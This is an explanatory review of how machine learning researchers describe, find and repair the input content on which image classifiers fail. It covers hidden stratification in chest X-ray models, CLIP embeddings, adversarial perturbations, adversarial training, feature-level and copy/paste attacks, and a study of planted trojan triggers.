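# Describing the input content that makes a model fail, and using the descriptions to improve robustness

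## What a failure description is and what it is for

A failure description describes in words the content of inputs on which a machine learning model performs worse than on others. Developers use these descriptions to repair the model and to decide where it is safe to use. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture, and one standard example comes from medicine.

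A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a neural network trained to detect the condition using CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The collection has labels for fourteen conditions, including pneumothorax, but not for drains. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled the test images by hand so that the team could score cases with and without drains separately.

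The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without. It had largely learned to recognise the drain used as treatment. It therefore tended to miss patients who had not yet been treated, and a pneumothorax is usually benign once treated but can kill if it is not.

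This did not show in the overall figure because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the cases with a drain but only 50% of those without. With that mix of patients, it still finds 86% overall, which looks respectable. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A labelled class contains subsets that nobody has recorded, and a model can fail on one of them without much effect on its average performance.

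Newer models have the same weakness. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks. With a simple classifier on top of the unchanged network, the best model reached an AUC of 0.964 for pneumothorax. One model, MedImageInsight, found 96.7% of small pneumothoraces when a tube was in the image, but without a tube, no model did better than guessing. Retraining the whole network raised MedImageInsight to 72.0% on the cases without a tube and another model, Ark+, to only 58.6%.

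Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, measured a much smaller gap in a different medical model, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. This is weak evidence of improvement because an automatic labeller assigned the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and three of the five images the team inspected by eye contained a drain despite the label "no drain".

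### Slices, error slices and spurious cues

A slice is a set of inputs that share an attribute, such as photos taken in snow. An error slice is a slice on which the model's error rate is clearly higher than on comparable inputs. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, make "clearly" precise with a margin ε: the model underperforms on a slice if

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε.

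They set ε to 10 percentage points for the models they trained. The choice is a matter of judgement, and a hospital might well want a smaller margin than a photo-sorting service.

The chest drain is a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Because of this cue, the model misses collapsed lungs that lack a drain and raises false alarms on healthy lungs that have one. A good failure description therefore includes both the class and the cue. "Collapsed lungs without a chest drain" describes the patients the model is likely to miss, while "X-rays without a drain" is too broad because it also includes healthy people whom the model judges correctly.

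### Why error slices arise

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted them by cause into rare content, spurious correlations and wrong labels.

A network can reach a low training loss without learning rare content, because rare content has little effect on that loss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture detector with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone and made up 81 of the 643 fractures in the test set. It missed cervical fractures more than four times as often as fractures overall.

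The chest drain is an example of a spurious correlation. Another is the ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles, which melanoma detectors have learned to rely on. Researchers can also create spurious correlations on purpose. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues selected 30,000 celebrity photos in which neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, then trained a network to detect neckties. The network correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without ties, but only about half of those wearing glasses.

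Wrong labels do damage when they cluster in one kind of content. Annotators may disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or people from one country may mislabel the street signs of another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give a medical example from MURA, a set of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist reread the images and found that only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". A network trained on the set had an AUC of 0.76 on that disease, against 0.91 overall. The disease was present in 43% of the relabelled abnormal cases, so rarity doesn't explain the low score. Metal implants were present in only 11%, yet the network did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98. The signs of the disease are also subtle, so the low score is probably due to both the wrong labels and the difficulty of the task.

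The right repair depends on the cause of the failure. Adding photographs helps when the content is rare, but if the new photographs have the same correlation or labelling mistakes as the old ones, the model may learn the same error again.

### Embeddings and the shared image-text space

Error slices can be found by sorting a table when the metadata record the relevant attribute. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* asks for separate evaluation on relevant subsets, which the US Food and Drug Administration also expects for approval, and notes that this requires metadata identifying those subsets. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata that developers have. CXR14, for example, had no column for drains. Most methods for finding error slices therefore use embeddings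 of the images.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an input. The numbers act as coordinates, and training moves inputs that the network should treat alike towards nearby positions, so two photos of beaches usually end up closer together than a photo of a beach and one of a kitchen. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the origin. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

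This is already enough to sort images by content without labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on the pneumothorax network's embeddings of the positive test images. A drain appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in the cluster with few errors. The same procedure separated almost nothing on the bone X-rays. Even where it worked, it produced only two groups of X-rays, and someone still had to look at them to see that the difference was the drain.

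A shared image-text embedding supplies the missing words. The best-known one is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that write their output into the same space. Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs:

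1. The image network computes an embedding of every image in the batch, and the text network does the same for every text.
2. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives a grid of about a billion numbers. Only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to real pairs.
3. Each row of the grid then serves as a multiple-choice question (which of these texts belongs to this image?), and each column as the reverse question.
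4. The program adjusts both networks so that the similarity of the real pairs rises and that of all the others falls.

After enough batches, a photo of a dog on a lawn lies close to the sentence "a dog on grass", even if nobody labelled that photo. CLIP can classify images by comparing them with the names of the classes. This way, it matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples ResNet-50 was trained on.

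In a shared embedding space, one can test a failure description such as "a stop sign in snow" by retrieving the images nearest to it and running the model on them. To describe a group of images on which the model fails, one can average their embeddings and look for the phrase nearest to that average. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Loher, Twu and colleagues, 2026) and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which present more recent Google models, each place text, images, audio and video in one space.

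CLIP handles negation poorly, which matters in the chest-drain case because the problem there is something absent. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) finds that models like CLIP give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same embedding. In a multiple-choice test on everyday photos, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption stated what was present, and 3% of the time when it stated what was missing. Larger versions did no better. A search for "no chest drain" may therefore return X-rays that show drains. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) offers a possible remedy. It reports evidence of a direction in CLIP's embedding space that corresponds to negation, and describes how to steer the model along it without retraining.

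### The order of work, and what a description allows

Work on failures of this kind has up to five steps: searching for inputs on which the model errs, describing in words what those inputs share, checking that the description is true, fixing the model, and measuring whether it became more robust. Some methods propose descriptions before searching for inputs.

The second step is necessary because a list of errors is easy to produce but hard to learn from. In the introduction to Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues describe using a standard network to pick out cars among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, where it made 155 mistakes. Scrolling through those images reveals little, partly because some of them are mislabeled cars. A developer can act on the description "photos of car interiors", which their method suggested for one group of mistakes.

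*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system fails on stop signs in snow. Once the company has this description, it can send test vehicles to snowy regions to collect more data, or delay the launch where it snows. The company could not make either decision from a folder of misread stop signs, because it would not know which future inputs are dangerous.

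Users need the same information. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* presents another pneumothorax detector and warns that it is not meant to be relied on for small pneumothoraces and should only help decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. A radiologist can follow that advice, but could not learn from an average accuracy which images deserve a second look.

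A description can also guide the repair. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* addressed the known tube problem by adding training images on which the edge of the collapsed lung was marked, so that the network could learn the actual sign of the disease. The final algorithm reached an AUC of 0.877, against 0.778 for established ones, and depended much less on tubes. The algorithms also differed in architecture and in the source of their training images, so the markings may not explain all of the improvement.

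A description needs to be checked before anyone acts on it, because it may be wrong. If the car in fact reads stop signs in snow as well as elsewhere, the company has spent its money on the wrong problem. Johnson and colleagues add that the attempted repair may make the model worse on other groups.

### Two meanings of robustness

The last step, measuring robustness, depends on which of two properties researchers mean by the word. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) defines both. Adversarial robustness is resistance to small, worst-case changes to an input, which are computed to make the model err and are often too slight to see. Distribution robustness, the property that failure descriptions concern, is steady performance when the mix of content changes. The paper's example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most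 water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A model that has learned to rely on the background does badly on a water bird in a forest, even though nobody has tampered with the picture.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, at most weakly predicted robustness to the differences that arise naturally between sets of photos. The two kinds of robustness can even conflict. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) examined twenty networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer adds perturbed images to the training data, and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did.

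Moayeri and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If the attacker can make only a fixed total amount of change, each additional feature the network uses forces the attacker to spread that change more thinly, so using spurious features alongside the real ones helps the network. The argument weakens when the limit applies to each feature separately, because the attacker can then change every feature up to its limit. In that setting, the network uses spurious features only if they are larger in scale than the real ones.

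Wang and colleagues go further and show that perturbed training data can reduce reliance on the spurious feature when the limit is of this second kind and the spurious correlation is of moderate strength. Their experiments use synthetic data built to match the theory. Moayeri and colleagues also measured the conflict in trained image networks, so the conflict is currently the better-supported finding for photographs.

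## What small adversarial perturbations show about a failure

To find an adversarial perturbation, the kind of small change that adversarial robustness guards against, an attacker reverses the aim of training. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

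Here x is the image, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation. The limit ε, called an ℓ∞ limit, is the most that any single value may change. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or 8 levels. An ℓ2 limit instead bounds the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label and minimises the loss for that label.

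### Gradient-sign and projected-gradient attacks

To raise the loss, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the image, which gives for every colour value how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train the network, computes it in one pass. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

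δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were exactly linear in the image, no other perturbation within the limit could raise it more. Real networks are close enough to linear for the method to work well. One network in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

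The gradient changes as the image moves, however, so several small steps usually do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Set any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit.
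4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) perturbed images in ten steps of 2/255, with the total change limited to 8/255. This was enough to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network give a chosen wrong answer 99.6% of the time.

### A linear example

A model with no hidden layers shows why such small changes have a large effect. Suppose it takes a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, and adds up the results. It outputs "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative.

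With ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by four levels and lowers each of the others by four. Nobody looking at the picture would notice the difference. Each change raises the score by only 0.0000157, but together they raise it by about 2.4. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, that can increase the probability of "dog" from 23% to 77%.

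Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by four levels at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less than under the adversarial perturbation. A model can therefore perform well on images from a noisy camera and still fail under attack.

The example also shows why the cause is hard to name. Each colour value contributes one part in 150,528 of the shift, so no particular region or object in the picture causes it.

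### What a developer learns from an attack

A successful attack proves that the model fails on a particular image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on that image. Attacking a whole test set gives the robust accuracy, a worst-case score that measures the share of images the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The perturbed images can also serve as training data.

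Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, because nobody can try every perturbation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the measurement is an upper bound, since a better attack may still lower it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, starts with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. One listed model's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluation added perturbations computed on a different network.

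A developer cannot learn from an attack which other inputs are at risk. The ordinary network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. Because every attacked image fails, the failures share no content that distinguishes them from successes, and there is no error slice to describe. A perturbation computed for one photo of a truck does not help predict which unaltered trucks the model will misclassify, whereas the chest-drain description helped a hospital identify the patients the model was likely to miss.

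### Whether perturbations carry content

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes, in a form that people cannot see.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays at or above some positive value even after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every image. A useful feature that isn't robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use both robust and non-robust features.

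Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take each training picture, choose a new label for it, and perturb the picture until the network gives that label.
3. Store the perturbed picture with the new label. To a person it looks like a plain mistake, such as a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

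When the team chose the new labels at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the team gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, became "horse". A network that learned from the visible content would call clean dogs horses and do worse than chance, but the second network still classified 43.7% correctly. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones. The perturbations were the only part of the training pictures from which the network could have learned the right answers.

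Several researchers published replies, and the original team answered each one. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A linear classifier that Goh trained on ten provably robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with the random labels, so part of the 63.3% may come from such traces. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the original team's ImageNet figure.) With the fixed labels, the classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so this objection doesn't undermine the stricter experiment.

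Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from mislabelled pictures without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to relabel the 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on what the first network learned, which is a form of distillation. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description but think it supports their view. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network will learn a connection that often holds. They think a second network can learn from the errors only if the errors contain something useful.

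Nakkiran's reply did the most to limit the claim. It describes an attack that looks for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained in the same way from different random starting points. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5% on clean pictures because it had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. This shows that perturbations without transferable content exist and are easy to find. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed otherwise, and that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

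Later work suggests that some attacks exploit quirks of one network, while others alter patterns that retrained copies of it also use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each perturbation also changed the answers of four retrained copies of the attacked network. With a small ε, a sizeable share of successful attacks barely affected the copies. With a larger ε, most attacks affected them too. The attacks that exploit quirks are easier to undo. Applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training restored the original label for 85.7% of the pictures made with a non-transferring attack, against 4.5% for ordinary PGD.

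In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the hidden patterns are. They built CIFAR-10 training sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and used them for ordinary training and for three methods that learn without labels. In the worst of the four cases, robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieves on natural pictures, and non-robust features gave 31%. The non-robust patterns seem to be largely shortcuts for learning from labels. That makes them a little like the chest drain, except that a radiologist could see and name the drain, while these patterns have no name.

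Perturbations look more meaningful when the attacked network has had adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation using a simplified problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of data. In this problem, adversarial training can align the gradient more closely with the line between the two centres, so that a perturbation makes an example look more like a typical member of the other class. The effect is limited in real networks. Salvatore and colleagues generated images that robust networks classify confidently and found signs of agreement with human perception in only a few classes. The next section covers attacks built from visible features, which are a more direct way to look for recognisable causes.

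### Why the perturbations exist

The linear example suggests that the large number of input dimensions causes the failure, and some theorems support this. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes one by Shafahi and colleagues. If the images of a class are spread out enough that their probability density stays below a fixed bound, then for any classifier, as the number of input dimensions grows, almost every image is either misclassified or within a small distance of one that is. But these perturbations don't fool people, so natural images probably do not meet the condition, and the explanation has to involve what networks learn.

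Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with at least 90% confidence. They sampled from this set by changing random noise until the network was confident, then measured how many directions the samples varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photos of a class. For an ImageNet network, they varied in over 130,000 of 150,528. If the set for "cat" extends in almost every direction, every picture of a dog lies close to some part of it. CLIP showed the same pattern, and its set for a string of gibberish was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

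Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy. This is suggestive, but the measured size may partly reflect how easily a network is fooled. The samples begin as noise, and most of that noise remains when a network needs only a tiny change to become confident.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a layer can represent many more features than it has numbers by storing them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer of two numbers stores three features as arrows 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so increasing one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. Few features are active at once on natural inputs, so the interference stays small. But an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up on one target, much as the tiny shifts did in the linear example.

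*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that adversarial vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in very small networks, but left open whether this extends to practical networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features to predict the best perturbation in small linear networks. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched their predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own direction, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

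They also tested image classifiers. In one, an attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the team limited the last layer to two numbers, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. The two-number network classified just 58.7% of clean pictures correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-number network, so the predictions were most accurate for a network that few people would use. The team concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

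Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, more superposition generally made networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also treats the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than the evidence from toy models.

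If Gorton and Lewis are right, perturbations look like noise because they change many features that have nothing in common except overlapping directions. Even a complete list of those features would not be a failure description, because it would not identify any content that ordinary inputs share.

### Adversarial training

Perturbations are still useful for repair. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

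minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the program repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the correct labels.

The attack has to run again for every batch because old perturbations lose their effect as the network changes. With ten PGD steps, each update takes ten extra forward and backward passes, so training requires roughly eleven times the usual computation.

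Robust accuracy has improved slowly. On RobustBench, an adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best entry in April 2026 reached 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. That entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The model's developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model on RobustBench reached a robust accuracy of 42.66%, with 75.22% on clean images.

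Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. The 2018 network classified 87.14% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network on the same list. The best current model seems to have nearly closed this gap, but ordinary networks have improved too, so *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with the best ordinary ones published up to the same year. Ilyas and colleagues would expect some loss, because a network that can't use non-robust features loses information that helps on clean images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network with less superposition can represent fewer features.

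The protection weakens beyond the chosen limit. Crawford and colleagues found that attacks on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could again alter the patterns it relied on once ε reached 32/255. The training set also limits what the method can repair, because every perturbed image is a near copy of one the developers already have. If they have no photos of stop signs in snow, adversarial training will not supply any. Developers have to measure whether the resulting robustness carries over to such natural changes in content, which a later section discusses.

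## Searching for recognisable features that cause errors

An attacker can search the images that a generator can produce rather than change individual pixels, which makes the result easier to describe. A generator is a network that turns random numbers into an image. Changing some of the internal variables computed by its layers usually alters whole shapes, textures or objects. Researchers call the result a feature-level attack.

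In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the ImageNet classifier ResNet50. Earlier attacks of this kind had mostly targeted small networks and simple datasets. They were inspired by the ringlet butterfly, whose eye-like wing spots stun predators. The spots work on many observers and from many angles, and anyone can describe them.

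### How a feature-level attack works

In the version that worked best, a generator called BigGAN draws a square patch, which a program pastes over one sixteenth of a photo. The generator's weights stay fixed. The attacker looks for a change δ to its internal variables:

minimise over δ the average of [ CE(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

Here x is a photo, t is a random transformation such as a blur or rotation, and l is a random position. A is the process of drawing the patch, transforming it and pasting it into the photo, and C is the classifier under attack. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class, which is the wrong answer the attacker wants. It is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%, so minimising it pushes the classifier towards that answer.

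The attacker cannot choose the photo, the transformation or the position, so the patch has to work on average across all of them. The visible feature is therefore more likely to fool the classifier in new photos too.

R is a regulariser, a penalty that steers the search towards patches people can interpret. It always includes the total variation (TV), which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and so discourages fine-grained noise. But the easiest way to make a classifier answer "fly" may be to draw a fly, which would reveal nothing about its mistakes. The team therefore also tried "disguised" attacks, with three more terms:

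R = λ₁·TV + λ₂·F + λ₃·H − λ₄·CE(C′(patch), target)

- F comes from a discriminator, a network that judges whether a picture is real or generated. Lowering F makes the patch look more realistic.
- H is the entropy of a second classifier's answer when it sees the patch alone. Entropy is low when one class gets nearly all the probability, so this term makes the patch look like some specific thing. The search is free to settle on any class.
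- The last term has a minus sign, so the search raises this cross-entropy. The second classifier, C′, then becomes less likely to see the target class in the patch.

The λs set the weight of each term. For C′, the team used adversarially trained networks because this made the patches easier to interpret.

The disguises do not always work. One patch with the target "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, but its colours and patterning also resemble a pufferfish. The attacks were fairly robust. The team printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each next to nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The classifier gave the target class an average probability of 0.312 on these photos, with wide variation.

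### Copy/paste attacks

Casper and colleagues searched for patches that make the classifier mistake bees for flies. The patches they found contained coloured balls, which suggested that the classifier treats a bee with colourful balls as a fly. To test this, they pasted a photo of a traffic light into a photo of a bee. The classifier had been 55% confident that the original photo showed a bee. With the traffic light added, it was 97% confident that the photo showed a fly.

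Such a copy/paste attack, in which pasting one natural image into another causes a misclassification, tests the interpretation. A synthetic patch may contain hidden patterns as well as coloured balls, and the patterns, rather than the balls, may fool the classifier. Pasting ordinary photos of the target class into other pictures gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024, far less than the synthetic patches did, so the patches must either exaggerate visible features or contain something people do not notice. Nobody had optimised the photo of the traffic light against the classifier, so its effect very probably comes from what is visible.

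A traffic light has bright colours, round shapes and a dark casing, and the test does not show which of these properties matters. It also does not show how common the failure is, because the team selected the images. For most pairs of classes, including this one, the team tried up to ten natural images, and it presents the six source photos out of 50 on which the pasting worked best.

In another case, pasting a blue object into a photo of an Indian elephant made the classifier label it "African elephant". The team then generated images that maximise the classifier's score for each species. The images for African elephants contained no more blue than those for Indian elephants, so the blue object seems to affect the label only when an elephant is also in the image. A feature-level attack can find such combinations because it searches using photos of the source class, here Indian elephants.

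Feature-level attacks can also supply training data. The team took five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, and trained the network on images of each pair, half of which had been attacked. Accuracy on the two-class task rose by 42 percentage points on average, but this does not show that the network would resist other types of attack.

### Automating the search with SNAFUE

In the bee case, a person had to look at the patches, think of an object that resembled them and find a photo of it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this with a method called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. They applied it to ResNet18, a smaller ImageNet classifier:

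1. For a chosen source and target class, create 30 synthetic patches and keep the 10 most effective.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the classifier, and use the activations of its second-to-last layer as embeddings.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each natural picture and each synthetic patch, giving less weight to coordinates on which the synthetic patches disagree.
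4. Keep the 300 natural pictures nearest to any synthetic patch, leaving out those for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely answers.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photos of the source class, and keep the 10 that raise the probability of the target class most.

The embeddings come from the classifier under attack because the aim is to find pictures that it treats like the synthetic patches, even if people see no resemblance. The search has to embed each natural picture only once, so it takes much less computation than pasting all of them into photos for every pair of classes.

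SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the team knew of from earlier work. The team then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five that the classifier most confused it with. This produced 50,000 natural patches, selected to exclude pictures of the target class. Of these, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photos of the target class and screened in the same way. The best natural patch for each pair succeeded at least half the time in about 19% of pairs.

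Dissimilar classes were much harder to confuse. With pedestrian detection in mind, the team tried to make the classifier mistake ten types of clothing for ten traffic-related objects. Only 1 of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded at least half the time, although the synthetic ones usually did. Either SNAFUE missed suitable natural pictures, or the synthetic patches relied on something that natural objects lack. In the second case, the synthetic patches would be little help in predicting which real scenes are dangerous.

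Many of the results for similar classes are easy to describe. Pasting cats onto images of envelopes made the classifier label them "carton", and pasting young children onto images of tandem bicycles made it label them "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the training data. Other mistakes, such as red and orange cars leading to the label "fiddler crab", seem to come from how the network represents images. The team also had a captioning model describe the patches and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and children, but the summary for the cars omitted their colour.

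Even people cannot clearly describe some sets of patches. To make the model mistake one breed of dog for another, SNAFUE selected pictures with brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the team could not tell which of these mattered. SNAFUE also found an unsurprising confusion, in which pasting African elephants into pictures of hippopotamuses made the model mistake the hippopotamuses for Indian elephants.

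A successful copy/paste attack reveals an association, but it doesn't establish an error slice. The pasted square covers about 15% of the picture, and real photos rarely show a cat floating on an envelope. To learn whether the association causes errors in practice, one would still have to test natural photos of cats near envelopes.

### Can people find planted triggers?

It is hard to tell whether these tools find the true causes of errors, because nobody knows the causes of ordinary bugs in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted bugs of their own. They altered a small share of the training data so that a ResNet50 would learn to give a chosen wrong label whenever a certain trigger appeared. Security researchers call such a planted weakness a trojan. There were twelve triggers, four of each type:

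- **Patches** are small pictures pasted into an image. A smiley, for example, led to the answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles** change the look of the whole image. Giving it the texture of elephant skin led to "ice cream".
- **Natural objects** appear in the image without any editing. A fork led to "cicada".

The patches caused the wrong answer in 92% to 98% of test images, the styles in 82% to 100%, and the natural objects in 31% to 43%.

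The team then used nine tools to produce pictures of each suspected trigger. They showed these to 1,000 people, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw those from all nine. The participants had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be correct 12.5% of the time.

With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a follow-up contest. Feature-level attacks and SNAFUE were among the best tools. The group that saw all the pictures did slightly better than any other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools reliably revealed the style triggers.

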